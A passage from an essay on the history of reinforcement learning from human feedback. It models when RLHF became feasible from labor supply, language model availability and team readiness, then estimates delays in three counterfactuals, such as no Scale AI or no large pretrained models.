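$$T = \max(L, M, S) + d$$

L is the date when a lab could buy suitable labor, M is the date when a good enough language model existed, S is the date when a team was ready to start, and d is how long the team then needed to make the method work.

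Labor was available by 2017 at the latest, and Irving was building his team in 2018. GPT-2 came last, in February 2019. OpenAI published its successful summaries 19 months later, in September 2020. By this account, the labor market could have developed about two years later without delaying RLHF.

RLHF still required human labor, but arguably not a labeling market. If the 2020 training set took 5,000 hours, the paper's nine authors could have labeled it themselves in about 14 weeks of full-time work each. The work would have been tedious, and they would have had to do it again for the next project. A lab could hardly run RLHF repeatedly this way, so paid labelers were one of the conditions for making it practical, even though they did not determine when that happened.

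### Three counterfactuals

The formula also gives estimates of how long RLHF would have been delayed past September 2020 if one ingredient had been missing. These estimates are guesses, and their ranges reflect only the doubts described below.

| What is missing | Estimated effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Scale AI in 2019 | Between 3 months earlier and 6 months later |
| OpenAI's safety-motivated team | 12 to 27 months later |
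| Large pretrained language models | 8 months to 3 years later, or longer |

Without Scale AI in 2019, OpenAI would have had to find another vendor or hire labelers itself. It hired its own in 2020 and finished the whole project within a year of publishing the GPT-2 experiments, so recruitment alone would probably have delayed the work by no more than six months. Scale's absence might also have saved time, because without a supplier that could return labels in half an hour, the team would have started with the batched collection it later adopted.

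If OpenAI had had no safety-motivated team but GPT-2 and GPT-3 had still arrived on schedule, someone else would most likely have started work on RLHF in June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 and customers found it hard to use. Anthropic needed at most 15 months to build its pipeline, with experienced people and OpenAI's papers to learn from. A team without those advantages might have needed twice as long, so a working pipeline would have arrived between September 2021 and December 2022.

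The delay would have been longer if imitation had satisfied the customers, or if Schulman had not taken up the method. It would also have been longer if Amodei is right about why OpenAI scaled up its models, because GPT-3 would then have been late too. It would have been shorter if a large company had noticed the work on translation and summaries and paid for more labels. Google had the researchers, models and money to do this, but LaMDA suggests it was not close to doing so.

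If only OpenAI had failed to build large pretrained language models, the delay to RLHF would have been short. Google published a model with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, eight months after GPT-2, and a team could have started from that. If nobody had built such models, RLHF would have been delayed for about as long as they were missing. Three years is a reasonable upper guess, because BERT had already shown in 2018 that pretraining improved results, and several companies were making their models larger. If companies had never built larger models, RLHF would probably have remained a way to train game-playing agents and make small improvements to translation systems, however many comparisons labs bought.
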